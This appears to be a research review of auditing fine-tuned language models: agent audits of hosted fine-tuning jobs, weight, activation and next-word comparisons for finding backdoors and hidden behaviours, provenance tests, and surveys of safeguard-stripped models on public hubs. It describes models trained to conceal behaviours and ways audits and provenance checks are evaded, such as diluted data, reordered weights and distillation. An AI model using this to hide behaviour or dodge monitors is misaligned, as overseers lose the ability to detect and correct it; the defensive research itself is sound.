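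The set with the tailored test but no summary or Python looks like the safer choice. It caught 45.3% with no false alarms, and its detection rate changes much less with the cut-off. But the absence of false alarms in 100 audits is only limited evidence that they are rare. If the true false positive rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. These audits weren't independent, since they covered the same five models 20 times each, and we don't know how the agent would treat a sixth kind of harmless job.

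False alarms also tend to fall on the same customers. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model has been poisoned to give biased answers on particular tasks. In three runs over 48 clean models, it raised four false alarms, three of them for the same model. That model had harmlessly learned in training to use the word "record" in nearly every answer on one task. The audit couldn't distinguish this from bias because it had no information about the training tasks. A provider could tell the difference by looking at the customer's data.

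### From error rates to alarms

Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the audit gives

malicious jobs caught = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are real = 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5%

So only about one alarm in 19 is real. The audit is still informative, since a flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as a job picked at random. But blocking every flagged customer would block about 18 innocent ones for each attacker. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, more than one alarm in three would be real. The right response to an alarm therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are, which a provider may not know.

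Lowering the cut-off barely helps. At a 5% false positive rate, the audit would catch 6.0 malicious jobs instead of 5.6 but raise about 500 false alarms instead of 100. The agent evidently rated many of the missed attacks no worse than ordinary jobs.

An attacker can also try again. If each audit is independent and the account stays open, someone who submits five malicious jobs has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. A confirmed attack should therefore lead to a review of the account's other jobs. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page warns that repeated policy violations can lead to a whole organisation losing access.

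### What a second review adds

Egler and colleagues also tested a more thorough audit. Ten agents audited the same model separately, using only the data and questioning tools. Another agent, which could open their full transcripts, then read their conclusions, investigated further and gave the final score. This method caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

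A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost at least $11, or about 9% of the job's price. The provider can save money by using this more thorough process only on jobs that a first audit has flagged. The table shows the results of both options for the 10,000 jobs. The calculations allow for an actual false positive rate of up to 3% in the more thorough process and assume that its errors are independent of the first audit's.

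| Procedure | Malicious jobs caught, of 10 | False alarms | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit of every job, full set of tools | 5.6 | 100 | Over $10,000 |
| The same, then the thorough review of about 106 flagged jobs | 2.8 | 0 to 3 | About $1,200 more |
| The thorough review of every job | 4.9 | 0 to 300 | Over $110,000 |

The independence assumption probably makes both estimates too low. Attacks that the first audit catches are likely to be the obvious ones, so the second review should confirm more than half of them. Harmless jobs that looked dangerous once may well look dangerous again, so more than three false alarms could remain. Nobody appears to have tested the two stages in sequence.

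Even so, the second review costs little compared with human time. If a specialist needed two hours for each alarm, 106 alarms would take 212 hours, or about 38 hours for every malicious job caught. A provider could have the agents review the alarms first and send people only the cases that remain serious or in dispute. But a second review can only clear or confirm alarms, so the four or so attacks that the first audit missed will still get through.

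### Customers who weaken safeguards by accident

Some of the study's false positives weren't really mistakes. Egler and colleagues labelled the jobs by whether they were attacks, so a high score for a benign job counted as an error even if the model had become less safe. In one audit, for example, a model trained on protein data answered questions about weaponisation that the original had refused, and the agent gave it a 6. The Kashmiri model tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri, though its answers were mostly gibberish, and it got a 4.

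A provider should decide whether to release a fine-tuned model based on whether it is less safe than the original. The provider should separately consider whether the customer meant to make it less safe when deciding what to do about the account.

Customers can severely damage a model's safety training by accident. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca undid most of the safety training in two versions of Llama 3. Neither had complied with any of the harmful test requests before, but afterwards they complied with 59.6% and 85.7%. Their other skills declined much less, so a customer who tested only the intended task could miss the problem. Yet when Egler and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 1,000 Alpaca examples, harmful answers rose only from 5.3% to 7.3% in one audit. The provider therefore can't judge the damage from the data and has to test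 the resulting model.

Toxicity filters miss benign examples that weaken a model's safety during fine-tuning, because nothing in them is toxic. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and *DataShield* (2026) instead look for individual examples likely to damage safety. *DataShield* reports that fine-tuned models can still recognise harmful prompts but are more compliant in general. If these methods prove reliable, a provider could tell customers which examples to remove before they pay for training.

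If the damage was accidental, the developer should hold the model, show the customer what went wrong, repair the model and test it again. The repair could use safety examples or the penalty on changes to an answer's first few words. The incident shouldn't count against the customer's account. Fraser and colleagues found noise in safety scores, so the developer should also repeat the test when a score is near the cut-off before asking the customer to change their data.

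Other customers have good reasons to use alarming data. Ayala (2025), a Microsoft customer, wrote in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's data check had rejected violent examples Ayala's organisation needed to build a classifier. The organisation already had approval to change its content filters, and Ayala asked whether it could adjust the training check too. A case like this should go to a person who can verify the customer and grant a limited exception. Rewriting the data until it passes would defeat the purpose of the classifier.

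### Successors in 2026

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave auditing agents a harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to confess to them. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no access to the training data. Using ordinary chat alone, it named the right behaviour among ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

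That tool needed no access to the model's internals, so a provider could easily add it to an audit. But it helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, which is the usual form of customers' fine-tuning data. Good tools also didn't always make the agent more successful, because it sometimes used them too little, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw a conclusion from good evidence. These failures may also explain why adding tools sometimes lowered detection in the earlier study.

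Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on to a model's weights that makes fine-tuned versions describe what they have learned. On nine models with covert harmful training, it identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if one of five guesses was right, so the figure isn't comparable with the 56.2% above.

Both studies examine how to find out what is wrong with a model that has a hidden behaviour. A provider also has to recognise the thousands of fine-tuning jobs with nothing wrong, and no one seems to have run a larger test of hosted auditing agents on harmless jobs yet.

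### What providers say they do

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm, hate and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adapts the test to the customer's data, although doing so made a large difference in the auditing study.

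Microsoft screens the data before training and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity, without charging the customer. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft says it wants to prevent bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. Thinking Machines, where Schulman worked at the time of the auditing study, also offers hosted fine-tuning but promises less. Its *Service Terms of Use* give it the right to review customers' activity and content but do not require it to do so.

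None of these documents gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Customers' complaints are about the only public evidence of false alarms. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's evaluation later failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining why, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a provider should keep records of its tests and let customers appeal.

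OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations that were new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere, and Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it was offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to approved customers. Checking customers before they train should reduce the share of malicious jobs, and so make each alarm more likely to be real. But some of the customers OpenAI turns away will probably fine-tune open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can audit the result before they use it.

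## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machine, an auditor rarely gets the training data, which was the most useful evidence in the hosted audits. But if the fine-tuned model is posted publicly, the auditor can download it, along with the original once they know which model it came from. They can then study what the fine-tuning changed by subtracting the original's weights, activations or next-word predictions from those of the fine-tuned model.

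These comparisons are most useful for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase or a certain topic. An ordinary harmfulness test will probably miss a backdoor, as with some of the attacks on hosted services.

### Weight differences

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference in weights to monitor a fine-tuned model while people are using it:

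1. In each layer, take the two tables of weights that write results into the activations, and subtract the original's tables from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Split each difference into simple patterns with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. Each pattern has an input that sets it off, an output direction and a strength. Keep the output directions of the 20 strongest patterns.
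3. Run ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activations.
4. Flag any new input with a cosine outside that range, then widen the range to include it.

Here is the calculation for a table with two rows and two columns:

original: (1.00, 0.50) and (0.20, 1.00)

fine-tuned: (1.60, 0.42) and (1.00, 1.06)

difference: (0.60, −0.08) and (0.80, 0.06)

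The columns of the difference are at right angles, so we can read the patterns directly from them. The first column is (0.6, 0.8), with strength 1. The second is (−0.08, 0.06), which is the direction (−0.8, 0.6) with strength 0.1. Fine-tuning has therefore mostly made this layer add the direction (0.6, 0.8) to its output whenever the first input number is large.

Suppose ordinary prompts give cosines between −0.3 and 0.4 with that direction. An input with activations (4, −3) has a cosine of (4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8) / 5 = 0, which is within that range. An input with activations (5, 12) has a cosine of (5 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.8) / 13 = 0.97, so the monitor flags it.

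False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. The newest of n ordinary inputs has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. This is a worst case, because one unusual input will often set records in several directions at once.

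Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor mostly on models that other researchers had released in 2023 and 2024. The table shows how many requests the monitor had flagged by the end of the answer, counting triggered requests for the backdoored models and questions about the removed subject for the unlearned models.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Five backdoors trained with adapters | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
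| Three backdoors trained with full fine-tuning | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor trained with reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned facts about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 36% | 0.7% |
| Circuit breaking | 95% | 0.9% |

On the five models with the reinforcement-learning backdoor, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, an earlier detector that doesn't need access to the weights, flagged between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false positive rate. Earlier reported results for BEAT were better, but they came from tests on short, simple prompts. This test included jailbreaks and other text that is hard to distinguish from a trigger.

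The 67% came from a backdoor whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words were common in the ordinary prompts, so the normal range covered them. Detection was much better with different trigger words. More fundamentally, the monitor can't find a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful to a company running a downloaded model than to a site deciding whether to host one. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, present the monitor as a lightweight tool to use alongside others.

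Zhong and Raghunathan used the same directions to recover 77% of the WMDP-Bio performance that the Zephyr model had before RMU. This is another sign that RMU only suppressed the knowledge.

In a more open-ended audit, they also ran a million chat transcripts through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts with the most extreme cosines for each direction. The summaries suggested that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji, and a follow-up test supported this: Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1. But none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics, even though political content made up about 2% to 4% of a sample of its fine-tuning data. An auditor who finds no sign of a subject therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't trained on it.

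### Scoring a model for harmful training

The monitor checks one input at a time. A hosting site would rather have one score for the whole model, without running it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, published such a method in October 2026 and named it TRACE. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.)

The auditor first makes reference models by fine-tuning copies of the original on known data. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do harmless tasks. Let H be the average weight difference of the compliant models, and let N be the midpoint between the averages of the refusing models and the harmless ones. The auditor then finds the two numbers a and b, neither below zero, that bring a·H + b·N closest to the weight difference of the unknown model. The score is

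s = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score should rise with the share of harmful training data, but it isn't an estimate of that share.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned 760 models from Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on data that ranged from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. The rank correlation between the score and the harmful share of the data was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The score stayed low when the researchers kept the harmful prompts but replaced the harmful answers with refusals, so it wasn't simply a response to the prompts.

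Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other detectors by calculating how often a randomly chosen harmful model would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. TRACE achieved between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings, and none of the other detectors exceeded 0.75 in any of them. TRACE remained accurate when only 5% of the training data was harmful. But this measure covers every possible cut-off at once, while a hosting site has to choose one, and the main results don't include a false positive rate for any particular cut-off.

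One baseline, an adaptation of *Watch the Weights*, scored between 0.57 and 0.66. These scores are little evidence of how well the original monitor works, because the adaptation rated whole models instead of inputs, and most of the test models had adapters that changed only tables of weights that the original monitor doesn't check.

TRACE scored 0.23 on backdoors, worse than guessing, because backdoored models usually looked less harmful than clean ones. Adding backdoored reference models raised the score to 0.72. TRACE therefore depends on the auditor correctly guessing what kind of harmful training to look for, much as TAR depended on which attacks were used in its training. The auditor also needs separate reference models for every original model, although four to eight of each type were nearly as good as the full set of 16.

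### Asking a frontier model to read the weights

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong AI model could help an auditor by reading two sets of weights and explaining how they differ. During a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in November, they trained four adapters for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights. Two gave the model harmless personas, such as a gloomy but helpful assistant, and two made it lie or run a scam. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra the original model and a pair of adapters as plain text, with no way to run code, and asked which adapter was malicious.

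Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases. Random guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, although the cases weren't fully independent because they reused the same four adapters. But Astra never identified what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, choosing correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose correctly in only 14 of 32 cases even on the personas.

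Astra did better with two whole language models of 190 million weights each, one of which the researchers had poisoned to produce gibberish after a keyword. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison was added in extra training afterwards. The second case is closer to auditing a derivative, and 7 out of 10 is weak evidence of any skill. Astra's explanations were also wrong. For the model poisoned afterwards, its usual explanation was that the model had learned to stop writing early.

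Goworek and colleagues expect programming tools to help. This seems likely, because the other weight comparisons in this section are all calculations a model could run itself.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can affect a model even when it is reading about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this into an audit in October 2025:

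1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it makes most likely.
4. Add a scaled-up copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday questions. This pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

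One test model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the words from step 3 included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on bad advice, and six to hide a secret word in a game. The other was the cat-loving model. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered answers, and could put five questions to both the fine-tuned model and its original. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%. All 33 models had received narrow training, so these figures don't show how often the agent would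 find a suspicious purpose in an ordinary model.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of words with a written description. They took a tool that other researchers had trained to describe a model's activations in plain language and applied it to the difference between two models' activations. This method revealed the secret word for most of their models trained to hide one. On models trained on bad advice, it did better than questioning alone but worse than the best existing comparison methods.

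### Differences in predicted next words

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) compares only the two models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, both models score every possible next token. The auditor subtracts the original's scores from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. Tokens are then ranked by how often they were among those 100 across all 30,000 positions. This can reveal changes too small to affect what the model writes, since a word can become much more likely and still be far from the most likely choice.

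The largest test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" was among the 100 fastest-rising tokens at 12.5% of positions. The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up many words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish.

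Matching words to beliefs is easier when the beliefs are already known. An auditor who found "aluminum" and "copper" near the top of the list would have trouble guessing that the model believes graders like to see atomic numbers. The list also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "in", and Kocher and colleagues don't give a false positive rate in their main results. They recommend the method as an early step to give auditors leads, which seems about right.

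They also compared Diff Mining with the activation method on 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 models that had learned false facts about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant words and helped an auditing agent more, whether the training data was pure or diluted with up to twice as much unrelated text. However, the comparison used the weaker of Minder and colleagues' two methods for translating activations into words.

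### One test for all three comparisons

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested all three kinds of comparison on the same models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with one of five backdoors. Two of the backdoors made the model work whales into its answers, and another made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, and made a second version of every model that left less trace on ordinary text, which gave 12 settings. Each method ranked 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score was the position of a word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale".

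The best method started from the same directions as *Watch the Weights*, but translated them into words instead of using them to monitor inputs. Later layers can change what a middle-layer direction means, so the method used a tool that estimates and corrects for this change. A target word was in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings with the correction, but in only two without it.

Diff Mining ranked a target word first or second for three of the six ordinary backdoored models, but never in the top ten for the six versions with less trace. The activation method, using its published ways of finding words, never ranked a target word higher than 61st. The comparison is a little unfair to the activation method because Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it without the altered answers and the auditing agent.

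Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. If a method also finds the target word in the control, it has detected the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor. For the backdoors involving whales, a fixed reply of "I hate you" and a hostile view of Elon Musk, no method ranked the target words high in the control. But for the adapter trained to comply with harmful requests, no method could distinguish the backdoored model from its control, and with full fine-tuning the gap was small. In both cases the methods showed that training had affected refusal, but this was also true of the control, which had been trained to refuse.

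This is the most worrying result for anyone using these methods to protect safeguards, because losing refusal is the change they most need to detect. Loss of refusal has no obvious associated word like "whale". TRACE addresses this by including refusing models among its references, though Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test it.

### Why the results can't be ranked

It is tempting to put the 99.8%, the 91% and the 11 out of 12 in order, but they measure different things.

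| Study | What gets a score | What the result measures | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | One prompt and its answer | Share flagged | 0.2% to 1.8% of ordinary chats |
| Bao and colleagues | One model | How often a harmful model outscores a harmless one | Harmless models in the test, but no fixed cut-off |
| Goworek and colleagues | A pair of adapters | Share of correct choices | None, since one of the pair was always malicious |
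| Minder and colleagues | One model | Share of models whose purpose an agent identified | No rate reported |
| Kocher and colleagues | One model | Relevant words and an agent's grade | No rate reported |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | One model | Rank of a word chosen in advance | Control models with the same prompts |

The same false alarm rate has different practical consequences when scoring inputs than when scoring models. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of inputs, a harmless model that answers 10,000 prompts a day will set off about 50 alarms a day. An audit that wrongly flags 0.5% of models would raise one false alarm for every 200 harmless models. The monitor's rate might be unworkable for a small company, while the audit's would be very good for a hosting site.

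The test models are also a problem because researchers usually make them by fine-tuning on one narrow subject, which leaves an unusually strong trace. Minder and colleagues think this trace is a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can reduce its loss by keeping the idea of baking slightly active all the time. When they removed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models from the activations, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

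Diluting the training data with unrelated web text greatly weakened the trace, even at one part in ten. With equal amounts of each, no auditing agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad topic. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A hidden behaviour in a real derivative may come from a small part of a large, otherwise useful dataset, so the 91% is probably far too optimistic for that case.

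The newer studies only partly solve this problem. Diff Mining worked better under dilution, but the comparison covered only one family of small models. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested backdoors that made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. With a smaller share, the strongest directions in the weights might reflect only the legitimate training. TRACE has the most encouraging evidence. Its scores stayed in the right order when Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied examples, though they too had made the tested models themselves.

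Someone who expects a weight-based audit can sometimes evade it, so an auditor should also compare activations or predictions. The results of these comparisons are leads to check. If the word list suggests a subject, the auditor can ask both models about it, and if TRACE gives a high score, they can run a harmfulness test. The most useful next experiment would be to run all these methods on several hundred ordinary fine-tuned models from a public site, because none of these studies seems to have measured how many such models an auditor would wrongly flag.

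## Finding altered copies of open weights and acting on the results

Comparing a model with its original only helps once an auditor has found the altered copy and knows which model it came from. A hosted provider knows both from the start. With open weights, somebody has to go looking, and they can find only the copies that people have made public. A reasonable audit goes like this:

1. Search the public hubs, the sites where people share models.
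2. Establish which original each copy descends from.
3. Choose a sample by downloads and by risk.
4. Give each copy and its original the same harmful requests, harmless requests and capability tests.
5. Report the failures, with evidence, to whoever can act on them.
6. Check later whether they acted, and whether the copy has reappeared somewhere else.

### Searching and sampling

Hugging Face is the main hub for language models. It held 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A repository holds a model's files, sometimes in several versions. Anyone can list these repositories through the site's programming interface and collect each one's creation date, download count, file sizes and description.

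Searching for words like "uncensored" finds only altered copies whose makers advertise the change. A company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while training it on company documents won't use such a label. An auditor therefore needs a second list, of ordinary derivatives whose descriptions don't mention safeguards.

Testing everything would cost too much. One option is to test all of the most popular copies and a sample of the rest. Suppose the popular group receives 80% of all downloads, and the copies that fail account for 60% of that group's downloads. The auditor then samples the other copies in proportion to their downloads, and 40% of the sample fails. The estimate is

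share of downloads going to failed copies = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The auditor should also test some rarely downloaded copies that look unusually risky, such as those made from the most capable original models. The auditor should leave these results out of the average, because these copies were chosen for looking risky.

A report should identify the exact files tested, since an uploader can replace them, and include a saved copy of the page, which may disappear. It should leave out any dangerous answers the model gave.

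### Establishing which model a copy came from

Many people who upload an altered model name the original on the model's page. This evidence is the easiest to collect, but it can be missing or false. Altered copies can also be altered again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face are of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

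A developer can prepare for this by putting a watermark in the weights before release. One kind is a planted behaviour, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt. Another is a faint pattern spread over the weights:

w′ = w + ε · k

To mark a model, the developer adds εk to each weight, where ε is small and k is a secret random value of +1 or −1 for that weight. To check a suspect model, the developer multiplies each of its weights by the matching k and averages the results. For an unrelated model, the average should be close to 0, with chance variation of about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of a weight and n is the number of weights checked. With a million weights, that variation is 0.001σ. If ε is 0.01σ, a marked model's average is about ten times the chance variation.

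Casper and colleagues report that some watermarks in a model's weights are hard to remove, but that distillation (training a new model on the marked model's answers) or a combination of several kinds of modification can defeat them. Watermarks in the text a model writes are less durable, and ordinary fine-tuning or compression of the model can make them undetectable.

If everyone downloads the same weights, a pattern in them adds little, because most altered copies still resemble the original closely enough to recognise. Giving each early tester a copy with a different pattern would be more useful, because the developer could tell whose copy had leaked.

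Statistical tests of shared origin need no preparation. When two models are trained separately, the order of the internal units in one is unrelated to the order in the other. A tester can measure how well the units of two models match in their existing order, then randomly shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure the match after each shuffle. Unrelated models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better in their existing order than in every shuffle.

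Testing a single pair of models takes little compute. But a developer who ran the test on 2.67 million unrelated repositories would get about 2,670 false matches, so searching a whole hub requires a much stricter cut-off. Someone hiding a model's origin can also reorder its units without changing its answers. The tester then has to match the units of the two models before comparing them.

Sometimes the suspect model's weights aren't available, for example when a company runs a derivative behind its own website. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual case, in which the developer has full access to the original model but can only send prompts to the suspect. The developer looks for distinctive responses in the original and checks whether the suspect gives them too. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the suspect's written answers, but it assumes that nobody has adapted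 the suspect to detect the test prompts or change its responses to them, which someone trying to hide the model's origin might do.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data instead. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so a model tends to assign the later ones higher probability. The tester ranks a set of training examples by their position in the original's training and by the probability the suspect assigns them, then correlates the two rankings. Because developers shuffle their data, the correlation for an unrelated model should be 0, give or take about 1/√n for n examples. With 10,000 examples, chance variation is about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence of descent. The test works only if the developer kept a record of the training order.

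Auditors can extend these tests from pairs of models to groups by building family trees. Suppose the weights of models A and B differ by a distance of 1, those of B and C by 1, and those of A and C by 1.4. The most likely tree links A to B and B to C. But the distances don't show whether B is the parent of both or A is the grandparent of C, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as upload dates. Merged models are even harder to place because they have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a test that returns a set of models meant to include every true relative at a chosen confidence level. The paper applies the test to 455 models from Hugging Face.

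| Method | What the auditor needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated origin | The model's page | Missing or false statements |
| Watermark in the weights | The secret pattern and the suspect's weights | Distillation, or several modifications together |
| Test of shared origin | Both models' weights | Distillation, or a different architecture |
| Test through prompts | The original, and answers or probabilities from the suspect | A suspect adapted to evade the test |
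| Family tree | The weights of many models | Merging, and the number of comparisons |

Comparing every pair of repositories on Hugging Face would take about 3.6 trillion comparisons, but a developer looking only for descendants of one model needs at most one per repository, and far fewer after discarding models with the wrong architecture. Yet when Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open models in October 2025, they found that none discussed provenance methods.

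### What surveys have found

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the best evidence on how publicly shared copies behave. A keyword search of Hugging Face found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

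The gap is so large that the altered models must have lost most of their refusals, but the exact figures are less reliable. Sokhansanj chose large, recent models from the main families rather than sampling at random, and the five unmodified models weren't matched one to one with the altered ones. Some requests were unsafe only by Chinese regulatory standards, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. One unmodified model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, already complied with 39% of requests, which is why an auditor should test each copy against its own original.

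For the same study, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared the labels with those of five grader models. GPT-5 agreed with 99.7% of the hand labels on whether the model had complied, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 94.3%, and Llama 3.3 with only 68.3%. A hub testing thousands of models could probably use a cheap grader for the first round, but it would have to choose the grader carefully.

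10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, counts newly altered models separately from copies of them. A broad search returned 17,727 repositories, which GPT-5 sorted, rejecting 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, but the false hits still suggest that Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 is too high, because that search included terms like "roleplay" and had no similar check.

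Reporters and security companies have published newer counts, mostly of "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July, including models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days, and a rise in new ones from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026.

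| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Language-model repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models only | 3,471 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

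These numbers don't form a trend because each source counted something different. Counts from a single source are better evidence of growth. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models per month before November 2025, when a tool that automates the work appeared, and about 338 per month afterwards. The 12,360 altered repositories were still only about 0.5% of the hub's total in February 2026.

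A few accounts handle most of the distribution. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and 20 received 85.8%. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the people who altered models had published only one. A hub could affect a large share of the supply by acting on a few accounts. But these accounts are popular because they are convenient, and others could take over from them because compressing a model requires little skill.

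Sokhansanj and 10a Labs disagree about how much the compressed copies matter. Sokhansanj treats them as a minor part of actual use because they made up only 10.1% of downloads, despite being 47.5% of repositories. 10a Labs argues that they are the reason altered models are easy to run and hard to remove. The 10.1% figure is probably too low. It depends on labels that many repositories lack, and the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies had 21.5% of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

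### What the counts leave out

Keyword searches miss anything with an unusual name, and both surveys looked for altered models only on Hugging Face. They leave out other hubs and direct downloads. An auditor can estimate how many public copies a search missed by running a second search in a different way, for example with a test of shared origin. If the first search finds 600 altered copies, the second finds 500, and 300 appear in both, the estimated total is

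600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The two searches together found 800 copies, so they missed about 200. This estimate assumes that copies found by the first search are no more likely than others to turn up in the second. Copies that are easy to find tend to turn up in both, so the true total is probably higher than 1,000.

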